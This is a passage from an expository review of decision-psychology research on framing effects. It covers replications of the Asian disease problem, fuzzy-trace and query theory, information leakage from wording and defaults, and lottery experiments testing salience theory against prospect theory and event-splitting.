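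A more direct way to avoid publication bias is to repeat the experiment in many places and report every result. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, did this for the disease problem and twelve other effects, in a project called Many Labs 1. They recruited 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 in the United States and 11 elsewhere. All participants answered on a computer, and the researchers specified their main analyses before collecting data. They replaced "the United States" with the name of the local country and removed the word "Asian", which Tversky and Kahneman had used to describe the disease.

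The effect was d = 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. The original result, converted to the same scale, was 1.13. Working back from the test statistic that Klein and colleagues report, the gap between the two wordings was about 29 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. (The bell-curve formula gives 24 points for the same d.)

The effect was also consistent across samples. It was statistically significant in 86% of them, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some samples may have fallen short of significance because they were small. Many had only 80 to 100 people, and with 80 people, an effect of this size would fail to reach significance about a quarter of the time. Klein and colleagues found no more variation between samples than chance would produce, and the effect did not differ detectably between laboratory and online participants,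 or between those in the United States and those abroad.

Effects can be larger when researchers repeat an experiment. Many Labs 1 also included the old survey question about whether a country should "allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy. The effect was d = 1.96, about three times the original 0.65, although it varied a good deal between samples.

The follow-up project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. It replaced the disease problem with another framing problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. A shopper is about to buy a calculator and a jacket, one cheap and the other expensive, and learns that one of them is on sale at another branch. The sale is on the cheap item in one version and the expensive item in the other, but the trip and the amount saved are the same. Among 7,228 participants,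 49% said they would make the trip when the cheap item was on sale, compared with 32% when the expensive one was (d = 0.40).

People seem to compare the saving in this problem with the price of the item, much as the buyer in Savage's example barely notices $500 on top of the price of a car. The result supports the general idea that people judge amounts relative to something else, but it can't count as a second confirmation of the disease problem, because nothing in this problem switches between gains and losses. It did hold up better than most findings in the project, where only 15 of the 28 replications produced a significant effect in the original direction and the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15.

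### A failed replication during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic made the disease problem much less hypothetical. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave a new version of it to 1,000 people in a large American online survey in September and October 2020. Respondents imagined they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. One group could loosen the rules either in a way that would save 200 of those 600 people or in a way that had a one-third chance of saving them all and a two-thirds chance of saving none. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and a third read both descriptions.

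The certain option was about 5 points more popular under the "saved" wording than under the "deaths" wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did, which is some, though not strong, evidence against an effect in this survey.

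The survey gives little support to the idea that people think harder about a danger they know and so pay less attention to the wording. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of Covid, compared with 6 points among those who said that nobody had. The first group responded more like the students of 1981, but it is too small for the difference to be reliable.

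The new wording may also have mattered. Respondents in the "saved" group read that the first option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to work out that 400 would die. Gaines doubts that this was the main reason, because the "deaths" group, whose text lacked this feature, differed more from the 1981 result than the "saved" group did.

Other researchers repeated the disease problem in the same year, some with Covid in the story and some with an unnamed disease. Gaines compares his result with 11 estimates from six other articles. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs 1 effect, though none was as large as the original. One failure alongside these results is a reason to expect exceptions, but it hardly overturns the general finding. Gaines slightly overstates how close the Many Labs 1 result was to the original. He gives its confidence interval as 53% to 67% of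 the original effect, but 0.53 and 0.67 are values of d. As a share of the original d of 1.13, the interval runs from 47% to 59%.

### Moral judgments and publication bias

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) covers 146 published experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared moral judgments, for example about harm to others or fairness, under a positive description and an equivalent negative one. The average effect in the between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50.

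McDonald and colleagues then looked for signs of publication bias. Small studies give less precise results than large ones, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the average. Here, small studies with weak effects were missing, and suspiciously many results lay right at the threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for this with a procedure called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the scatter is symmetrical and then recalculates the average. After 93 additions, the effect fell to d = 0.22.

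For the disease problem, 0.60 is a better estimate of the framing effect than the trim-and-fill figure of 0.22. The 0.60 comes from Many Labs 1, which reported all of its samples. The lower figure is based mostly on the same scenario. Of roughly 240 effect sizes in the between-subjects data, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from modified versions of it, about 85% in total. Trim-and-fill attributes any asymmetry in the results to missing studies, but small studies can also differ from large ones in their methods or participants, and the method probably corrected too much here. For moral questions that nobody has tested on the scale of Many Labs 1, the lower figure is a good reason not to expect a large effect.

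### Which designs give larger effects

The size of the effect depends somewhat on the scenario. McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.55 for the unmodified disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. Changing the number of lives or replacing the disease with another catastrophe did not noticeably weaken the effect, so the lower average must come mainly from the few dozen results based on quite different scenarios, such as trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

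In the same data, the effect was 0.51 when lives were at risk and 0.43 when they weren't, 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, and 0.50 both online and in person. None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The comparison involving lives is weak, though, because only 25 of the effect sizes came from scenarios where no lives were at risk. A board's decision about redundancies belongs in that smaller group.

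McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.67 in within-subjects experiments, where participants could make their answers agree. Seeing both versions therefore does not reliably make people consistent. The 0.67 is not evidence that within-subjects designs produce larger effects than between-subjects ones, because d is calculated differently in each. In a within-subjects study, it is the average change in a person's answer divided by how much those changes vary from person to person, while in a between-subjects study the divisor is how much people's answers vary.

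The largest differences come from how fully the text describes the gamble. Leaving out one half of the description can remove the framing effect, while leaving out the other half can double it. Psychologists have used these omissions to test an alternative to prospect theory.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

According to the psychologists Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people rarely base decisions on exact numbers. They extract the gist, the simplest version of the information that still distinguishes the options. The crudest gist is a category, such as "some" or "none". If that doesn't distinguish the options, people make a rough comparison, such as "more" or "less", and turn to finer detail only if that fails too.

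In the jobs problem, the "saved" wording reduces plan A to "some jobs are saved" and plan B to "some jobs are saved, or none are". Both plans may save some jobs, so the board compares saving some with saving none, and plan A looks better. The "lost" wording reduces plan A to "some jobs are lost" and plan B to "some jobs are lost, or none are". Losing none is better than losing some, so the board gambles on plan B. This explanation does not require a curved value function or decision weights.

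Fuzzy-trace theory and prospect theory make different predictions when part of an option is left unstated. Suppose the board paper describes plan B only as "a one-third chance that all 600 jobs are saved" and leaves out the two-thirds chance that none are. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero adds nothing to an option's value, so omitting it should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, both plans now reduce to "some jobs are saved", which removes the reason for preferring plan A.

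*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,119 people in China, repeating an experiment by Kühberger and Tanner on Americans and Europeans. Participants made choices about four problems, including contaminated drinking water and a disease in fish. Each person read either positive or negative wording, with one of three descriptions of the gamble. The table shows the share who chose the gamble.

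| Description of the gamble | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44% | 65% |
| Without the "none" outcome | 57% | 54% |
| Only the "none" outcome | 31% | 76% |

With the complete description, the wording shifted choices by about 21 points. The effect vanished when the text omitted the possibility that none would survive or that none would die, and it more than doubled when the text mentioned only that possibility. The earlier experiment had produced the same pattern. The disappearance of the effect is the important result, because it contradicts prospect theory's prediction and matches fuzzy-trace theory's. It is less of a problem for salience theory, in which the comparison with zero is also what attracts attention, as long as readers do not fill in the missing zero themselves.

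In a further experiment with 906 people, Zhou and colleagues made one option better than the other. When the gamble would save 20% fewer children on average than the certain option, 44% of people chose it under the positive wording and 70% under the negative wording. When it would save 20% more, the figures were 50% and 70%. So the effect of wording does not depend on the two options being equal, and a 20% change in the average outcome mattered less than the choice between "saved" and "damaged", as we would expect if people rely on gist. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if one option were several times better.

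The main problem with the evidence is that shortening a description also removes information. Someone told only of a one-third chance of saving everybody has to guess what happens otherwise, and might assume that a few people would still survive. Kühberger and Tanner's result and its Chinese replication therefore fit fuzzy-trace theory without proving it, especially since *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which parts of each option are spelled out.

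### Query theory

According to query theory, people choose by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why should I choose plan A?" and then "Why should I choose plan B?", and thinking of reasons to answer each one. The frame influences which question comes first. The first question tends to produce more reasons, because thinking of them makes it harder to recall reasons for the other plan. People then choose the plan with the stronger set of reasons.

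A director who reads about jobs saved might first think of arguments for the certain plan, such as that 200 families keep their income and the board avoids a disaster. Fewer arguments then come to mind for the gamble. A colleague who reads about jobs lost might start with the chance of avoiding redundancies altogether, and then think of fewer arguments for the certain plan. Query theory and fuzzy-trace theory could both be right, because query theory describes how people search their memories for arguments and fuzzy-trace theory describes how they simplify the options.

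*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers on risky choices, choices between present and future rewards, and choices between products with several attributes, so its findings are not specific to the disease problem. The frame changed the order in which people thought of reasons (d = 0.34 across 11,202 participants). The order and content of those reasons statistically accounted for part of the frame's effect on choice, but not all of it.

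The most informative studies deliberately changed the order of the participants' own queries, not the order of the options on the page, often by asking people to write down their reasons for one option before their reasons for the other. This intervention reduced the frame's effect on choice by more than half, from d = 0.92 among 1,680 participants without it to d = 0.39 among 1,720 with it.

This is better evidence than a correlation between thoughts and choices, because the experimenters controlled the order of the thoughts. But it shows that order can counteract a frame, not that frames normally work through order. If the "lost" wording pushed people towards the gamble for some unrelated reason, such as the appeal of "none", asking them to begin with arguments for the certain option would still push them back and shrink the gap between the frames. The other results also suggest that order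 is only part of the explanation, since a frame has a fairly modest effect on the order of people's thoughts, and a substantial effect on choice remains after experimenters change that order.

Composto and colleagues suggest that query theory could describe the mental process behind loss aversion in prospect theory. That would help explain choices in which people weigh a gain against a loss, but not the disease problem, where prospect theory accounts for the reversal without loss aversion.

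## Whether equivalent wordings carry the same information

Prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory and query theory are all attempts to explain why people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Some researchers object that the two descriptions don't give the reader the same information. If a reader learns something from "200 will be saved" that they don't learn from "400 will die", choosing differently may be sensible, and the framing effect is no longer evidence of irrationality. The extra information could come from what the words mean, or from the speaker's choice of those words over others.

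### The "at least" reading

Many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and the psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that this could explain the disease problem. If they also read the number of deaths as a minimum, the certain programme saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average either way, so people who switch to it under the second wording are responding correctly to the facts as they understand them.

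Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people. The margin of error on the second gap is therefore about 22 points either way, so the word might have removed the effect or left it unchanged.

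In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 online workers per group. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in a yearly classroom exercise. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain programme under "saved" and 25% under "die", a larger gap than Mandel found without "exactly". Mandel published a reply to the replication on his website.

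In a further experiment, which *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* summarises, he asked participants how they had understood the number. The framing effect appeared among those who read it as "at least" but not among those who read it as exact, and it reversed among the few who read it as "at most". This fits his theory, but participants were not randomly assigned to these readings. Someone who already liked the certain programme might have read its number as "at least" for that reason. Adding "exactly" is a better test because the experimenter randomly chooses who sees the word, although some readers may still treat the number as a minimum.

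McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, share Mandel's doubts about calling framing effects irrational but find this explanation unconvincing. They point out that similar effects occur with money gambles, where people are unlikely to read a sure gain as a minimum.

### Options with half the description missing

The standard disease problem gives both possible results of the gamble but only half the result of the certain programme. The "saved" version leaves out the 400 people who die, and the "die" version leaves out the 200 who live. Kühberger reported in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he stated both halves, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Several later studies had the same result.

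Those studies were typically small, with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. If complete descriptions reduced the effect to 10 points, with 25% choosing the gamble under one wording and 35% under the other, an experiment with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Repeated failures to find an effect are therefore weak evidence that there is none.

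In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou systematically tested how the options are described. A text can mention only the good side of the certain option, only the bad side, or both, and the same goes for the gamble. This makes nine descriptions in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, which can be paired to give 81 possible framing experiments, including the disease problem. They tested 906 online participants and 521 students. After they allowed for these differences in description, a considerable effect of gain and loss wording remained. It also remained when both options were described completely, though only 97 people took part in that comparison.

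In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. The sample resembled the US population in gender, race, region and income, but had a larger share of graduates. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, a failing investment and a wildfire. Of the participants, 477 read complete descriptions. The table shows how often participants chose the gamble, and its examples use the numbers from the original disease problem.

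| Description of the options | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: half of the certain option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Complete: all of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| "200 saved" or "2/3 chance none saved"; "400 die" or "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
| "400 not saved" or "1/3 chance 600 saved"; "200 do not die" or "2/3 chance 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

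Completing the descriptions reduced the standard effect to about two-fifths of its size. The exact proportion is uncertain because only 118 people saw the standard version. The evidence that some effect remained is much stronger, because it was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios and did not depend on which option came first.

DeKay and Dou explain the large swings in the table with a simple score. An option gets +1 if the text gives only its good side, −1 if it gives only its bad side and 0 if it gives both. The gamble's score minus the certain option's score predicts how attractive the gamble will be. In the standard problem, this difference is −1 under the gain wording and +1 under the loss wording. In DeKay's data, each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by about 2.4.

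The "at least" theory predicts the same scores, because an option looks better when readers take "200 saved" as a minimum and worse when they take "400 die" as a minimum. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers respond to the tone of a description or infer different numbers from it. But both explanations predict no framing effect when the descriptions are complete, so neither can explain the remaining 10 points.

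DeKay suggests that the remainder comes from negations. The complete gain wording describes the certain option's bad side as "400 people will not be saved", which helps that option because it sounds milder than the gamble's "no people will be saved". The complete loss wording describes the certain option's good side as "200 people will not die", which hurts that option because it sounds weaker than the gamble's "no people will die". When DeKay allowed for milder negations in the model, it predicted a remaining effect 39% as large as the standard one, close to the 42% in the table. He did not preregister this model, and he estimated the strength of the negations from the same data, but the model also fitted the two earlier samples well.

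If he is right, even the complete descriptions differ in tone, though the facts they give are nearly the same, because everyone in the story who is not saved dies.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Information leakage can occur even if listeners understand every number exactly, because the phrasing may hint at what the speaker knows or thinks. Sher and McKenzie therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them gives listeners no reason to draw different conclusions relevant to the decision.

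A glass with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty. But people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full earlier, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence about the earlier level.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment that measured this tendency in speakers. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour often came up more than expected. Participants tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected. When each colour came up three times, 83% reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one.

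Bayes' rule shows how much a listener could learn from the speaker's choice of wording. Suppose the listener thinks the two kinds of die are equally likely, and then hears that black came up three times out of six. The probability that black is the rare colour is now 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had said that white came up three times out of six, the probability would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a listener who drew the same conclusion from both would be ignoring evidence.

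Listeners do seem to use such clues. In another experiment, researchers gave participants one full cup and one empty cup and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After pouring, both cups held the same amount, but participants asked for a half-empty cup chose the one that had started full more often than those asked for a half-full cup. The same happened with quarters and three-quarters. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose, so they were probably not trying to give the answer the researchers wanted.

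Wording can also reveal an opinion. In an earlier study by other researchers, people gave a larger budget to a research team when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied the speaker's side by having participants read about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and report the record to a supervisor. Those with the brilliant team were more likely to report successes rather than failures. A supervisor who treats positive wording as a sign of a good team is therefore making a reasonable inference.

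### Whether these inferences cause framing effects

People might draw such inferences without basing their decisions on them. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested the link between inferences and decisions in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, using 414 students and a fictional basketball player. One group rated the player's value to a team at 4.93 out of 10 after reading that he "made 40% of his shots", and at 3.42 after reading that he "missed 60%" (d = 0.81). A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. Their estimates averaged 42% of shots made after the "made" wording and 49% after the "missed" wording.

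Each member of a third group received one of these estimates and read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Their ratings still differed, averaging 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had seen "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had seen "missed" (d = 0.40).

So different beliefs about the typical player are enough to create a gap in ratings, even when everyone reads the same balanced description. The experiment doesn't show that readers normally form these beliefs unprompted, because the researchers asked one group for estimates and gave those estimates to another. The text also called the player's record "quite unusual", which may have enlarged the effect.

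A second experiment provides some further support. Participants who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, but the usual effect for a medical treatment. Someone who already knows the typical shooting record has little to learn from the wording. The first experiment found no significant difference of this kind, though Leong and colleagues had not designed it to look for one.

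The evidence is thinner for choices between a certain option and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of the two disease programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee that initially thought both preferences equally likely could infer that the chance the speaker favoured the certain programme was about 63% after hearing "saved" and about 27% after hearing "die".

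But whichever programme they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die. The standard disease problem uses "saved" for both programmes or "die" for both. For information leakage to explain the result, a speaker who uses "saved" throughout would have to be hinting at the programme with the certain outcome in particular. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has established this. Leakage is therefore a good explanation for why people prefer "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef, but it remains speculative for the disease problem.

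### Defaults as recommendations

The choice of a default can be informative in the same way. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that defaults work partly because policymakers reveal their attitudes by choosing them, and people take the default as the recommended option. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default might reasonably conclude that her employer thinks saving is wise. Default effects can also have other causes, such as the effort of switching, so implied recommendations explain only part of why people stay with a default.

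A tick beside plan A on the board paper could act as a recommendation from the drafter. Unlike a written recommendation, it comes with no reasons the board can examine.

People who treat a default as a message may also decide to reject it. Krijnen (2018) argues that they consider the beliefs and intentions of whoever set the default, and how others will interpret their own decision, so a default can backfire. For example, a customer who finds an expensive warranty already in the basket may suspect that the shop added it to increase profits.

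### When the inference is reasonable

A listener can learn from a frame only if the speaker's choice of it depends on something relevant. Suppose the person reporting the die rolls tosses a coin to decide which colour to mention. "Black came up three times" is then equally likely with either die, and the listener should stay at 50%. The same is true if someone has paid the speaker always to mention black. A listener who doesn't know about the payment will still move to 70%, misled by a true statement. One who suspects that half of all speakers take such payments should move only to about 57%.

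In a framing experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information, but participants usually don't know this. McKenzie and colleagues compare participants' responses to visual illusions, in which habits that work well for seeing real objects produce errors on a flat page. Responding to a speaker's wording may likewise be a good habit in conversation, even if it causes errors in the laboratory.

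This justifies the participants' responses, but a speaker with an agenda can still exploit them. Sher and McKenzie asked some people to persuade a listener to choose the certain programme and others to argue for the gamble. The first group was more likely to use the "saved" wording for both programmes, so ordinary people have some idea of which frame will help their case. If the drafter of the board paper also chooses the wording to persuade, a director who takes "saved" as an honest sign of plan A's merits will move in the direction the drafter intended. The wording may still reveal what the drafter wants, but that is useful only if the director recognises it as a preference and has some reason to trust the drafter's judgement.

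McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people often have no complete ranking of their options. A board might care about both guaranteeing some jobs and keeping a chance of saving them all, but not have decided how much of one to give up for the other. Neither plan would then be a mistake, and the board could choose differently under different wordings without acting against its values. This gives the drafter more influence, because the wording determines a choice that the board's values leave open.

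McKenzie and colleagues also accept a limit to this argument. Inconsistent choices that are harmless separately can lose people money when combined. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money gambles, most people chose a combination that was $10 worse than another available combination, whatever happened. Neither information leakage nor an incomplete ranking can justify that choice. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations are common outside the laboratory.

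Kahneman believed that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. The evidence is mixed. In two experiments by the psychologist Frisch, 69% and 47% of the participants who had answered the disease problem inconsistently said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. When McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions, the average participant rated responding differently to them as slightly reasonable, at 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3. Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. These ratings come only from the 53% who passed a comprehension question, and people can be wrong about what is reasonable. Still, researchers can't assume that participants regard their own inconsistency as a mistake.

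Whether a framing effect is independent of substance therefore depends on what counts as substance. If substance means only the outcomes and their probabilities, the effect of about 10 points found with DeKay's complete descriptions is independent of it. If substance also includes what a reader can reasonably infer from the wording, many framing effects depend on it, especially when a knowledgeable speaker describes a single feature to someone who doesn't know what is typical. But a drafter already set on getting plan A approved would write "saved" whether or not it was the better plan, so the board can learn nothing about the plan's merits from the word.

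## Tests of salience theory with lotteries, prices and taxes

Lottery experiments remove most of the hints that wording can carry, because participants see every payoff and its probability. Researchers can also use them to test salience theory directly against prospect theory, by keeping each lottery's payoffs and probabilities the same and changing only which payoffs from the different lotteries occur together. Of the two theories, only salience theory predicts that this change can reverse people's choices.

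### Changing which payoffs occur together

The Allais problem suits this test. In one of its two choices, lottery 1 gives a 33% chance of $2,500 and lottery 2 gives a 34% chance of $2,400. The experimenter can draw the lotteries separately or let a single draw decide both:

| Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays | Chance with separate draws | Chance with one shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $0 | 21.8% | 0% |
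| $0 | $2,400 | 22.8% | 1% |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 11.2% | 33% |
| $0 | $0 | 44.2% | 66% |

Each lottery has the same odds in both columns. With separate draws, the top row stands out most. At the usual setting of δ = 0.7, it counts for about 545 in favour of lottery 1, while the second row counts for about 383 against it. With a shared draw, the combination in the top row can't happen, so the second row stands out most and lottery 2 becomes more attractive.

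In the other Allais choice, both lotteries also pay $2,400 with a 66% chance, and most people switch from lottery 1 to lottery 2. Salience theory predicts that people will not switch if a single draw determines the payoffs of both lotteries.

When Bordalo and colleagues displayed the lotteries with a shared draw, 80% of participants made the same choice with or without the extra payment, and most of them preferred lottery 2. The rest switched in no clear direction. When they instead displayed separate draws as four states, 35% of participants changed their choice in the way the model predicts. The result also held when they described the shared draw as the throw of a single die, and when they replaced the lotteries with uncertain real-world events.

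In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto report a larger test at the University of Lausanne. They gave 283 people a series of Allais-type choices and varied the pairing of payoffs. When they fitted one model to everybody, prospect theory did best, and they could reject both salience theory and expected utility. They then used a finite mixture model, which allows for several types of people and estimates each person's type. Prospect theory best described 38% of participants, salience theory 34% and expected utility 28%.

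Sorting people into types always produces some division, so the researchers tested the division on choices they had not used to make it. Salience theory predicts preference reversals (choosing the safer lottery but pricing the riskier one higher). The people classed as salience types showed significantly more of these reversals than the others did.

### Small chances of large gains

Salience theory also predicts when people will take risks. Bordalo and colleagues offered 35 versions of a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff. In one version, 80% of people chose a certain $20 over a 5% chance of $400. In another, 65% turned down a certain $2,100 for a gamble that paid $2,480 with 5% probability and $2,080 otherwise.

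Both gambles risk $20 to gain $380. But losing the first gamble leaves a person with nothing, and a zero stands out. Losing the second leaves $2,080, which hardly differs from $2,100, so the possible gain attracts more attention.

Prospect theory with its 1992 parameters predicts the first choice incorrectly. It assigns a value of about 26 to the 5% chance of $400 and about 14 to the sure $20, which implies that most people would gamble. But estimates of the value function's curve vary between studies. Bordalo and colleagues mention one by Wu and Gonzalez in which the function is a square root, and with that curve prospect theory predicts the majority choice in both versions. The experiment is therefore evidence against one calibration of prospect theory more than against the theory itself.

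Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020), in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, studied such gambles more systematically. A lottery is right-skewed if it has a small chance of an unusually large payoff, as a state lottery does, and left-skewed if it has a small chance of an unusually bad one. In their first experiment, 62 students chose between playing a lottery and receiving its average payoff for certain. All the lotteries had the same variance, so only the skewness and the average differed. The students chose the lottery more often when it was more right-skewed and when its average payoff was higher. Salience theory predicts both results, but so does prospect theory with suitable curves.

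Their second experiment distinguishes between the theories. Students chose between pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance but opposite skewness. In the example below, lottery L is left-skewed and lottery R is right-skewed. The payoffs are in an experimental currency, and the researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen decision.

| Pairing | Chance | L pays | R pays | Difference |
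|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 64% | 135 | 81 | 54 in favour of L |
| Opposed | 36% | 60 | 156 | 96 in favour of R |
| Matched | 36% | 60 | 81 | 21 in favour of R |
| Matched | 28% | 135 | 81 | 54 in favour of L |
| Matched | 36% | 135 | 156 | 21 in favour of R |

The largest difference favours R under the opposed pairing and L under the matched one. Across 192 students, the share choosing R was about 13 percentage points lower under the matched pairing. With much more skewed lotteries, where salience theory predicts little or no change, over 90% of choices were for R under both pairings. Of the 192 students, 113 were new participants in a preregistered replication, requested by a referee, which gave nearly the same result.

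### Splitting one event into several

These experiments changed how often some payoffs appeared, as well as how payoffs were paired. In the table above, the opposed pairing takes two rows and the matched pairing takes three. L's good payoff of 135 and R's poor payoff of 81 each appear once under the opposed pairing and twice under the matched pairing. If people give extra weight to a payoff they see twice, they will move towards L for a reason unrelated to salience theory. The Allais experiments have the same problem, because the $2,500 appears in two states when the draws are separate and in one when the draw is shared.

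Dividing one event into several, with the same payoff and total probability, changes how much weight people give it. Psychologists and economists call this event-splitting. Starmer and Sugden showed in 1993 that it distorted tests of regret theory, the theory that people choose so as to avoid wishing they had picked the other option. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that splitting the outcomes could eliminate the Allais paradox even when the split did not make the shared payoff more salient.

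*Salience or event-splitting* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024) aimed to distinguish the two explanations. It tested 296 students in Beijing with three sets of Allais payoffs. For about half of the students, the number of states on screen changed with the pairing, as in the earlier studies. The others always saw five states, and each payoff appeared with the same displayed probabilities whatever the pairing. The table shows how many percentage points higher the net rate of the Allais pattern was with separate draws than with a shared draw. The net rate is the share of people who showed the pattern minus the share who switched in the opposite direction.

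| Payoffs | Number of states also changes | Always five states |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1: the original Allais amounts, scaled down | +46 | +11 |
| Set 2 | +24 | −1 |
| Set 3 | +28 | −14 |
| Average | +33 | −1 |

The first column reproduces the earlier findings. In the second, the average effect disappears, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The 11-point effect on the original Allais amounts could still count as support for salience theory, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the third set produced a slightly larger effect opposite to the theory's prediction.

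This is a serious problem for the 2012 model. Its formula implies that splitting a state in two makes no difference, because both halves contain the same payoffs and so are equally salient. Prospect theory's formula doesn't predict the large effect in these experiments either.

It may still be an effect of attention in a looser sense. Guhling (2026), a working paper on event-splitting, gives the example of a bicycle insurance offer. An insurer who divides one risk into several must also decide where to put each item, so the number of items and their prominence can increase together. The drafter of the board paper in the 600-jobs example could similarly divide "plan B fails" into failure through a lost contract, a strike or a bank's refusal to lend. The total chance of failure would stay at two-thirds, but the board might well give it more weight.

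The results for skewed lotteries are harder to interpret. Loewenfeld and Zheng closely followed Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's design but found the opposite effect. For the less skewed pairs, students chose R in 56% of cases under the matched pairing and 42% under the opposed one. Extra weight on repeated payoffs can't explain this, since it should also have made R less popular under the matched pairing. When the number of states stayed the same, the figures were 53% and 51%.

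By then, three teams had run versions of this comparison. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster replicated their original result in a further study, and Ostermair replicated it independently. But when the display stayed constant, none of the three teams found the effect that salience theory predicts, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Loewenfeld and Zheng conclude that these choices are either noisy or sensitive to small details of the design.

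Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) developed a task to sort people by how they respond to the way payoffs are paired. On average, participants responded in the opposite direction from the one salience theory and regret theory predict, and a minority of participants accounted for this pattern.

These findings also cast doubt on the Lausanne figure of 34% salience types, because that experiment changed the display along with the pairing. Some of the people classified as salience types may have been responding to repeated payoffs. Event-splitting less easily explains why the same people showed more preference reversals, so the classification probably captures a real difference between people.

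Salience theory's predictions have held up best where it shares them with prospect theory, such as the taste for small chances of large gains. Its distinctive prediction, that changing only how the lotteries' payoffs are paired shifts choices in a particular direction, has mostly failed in experiments that control for how the options are displayed.

### Objections to the model itself

Kontek objects to the mathematics of salience theory because it makes a lottery's value jump suddenly. Continuous weights remove these jumps, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster argue that continuous models also avoid the theory's most extreme implications.

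Continuous weights do not solve every problem. Bordalo and colleagues describe two lotteries that depend on the same roll of a die:

| Die shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second lottery pays | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Both lotteries give an equal chance of every amount from 1 to 6, but the last column stands out, so the model predicts a preference for the first lottery. It still predicts this preference if the second lottery pays an extra 0.1 on every roll, although the second is then at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach some, such as 6.1. This choice violates a form of dominance that compares the lotteries' odds. Using salience itself as a continuous weight gives the same result.

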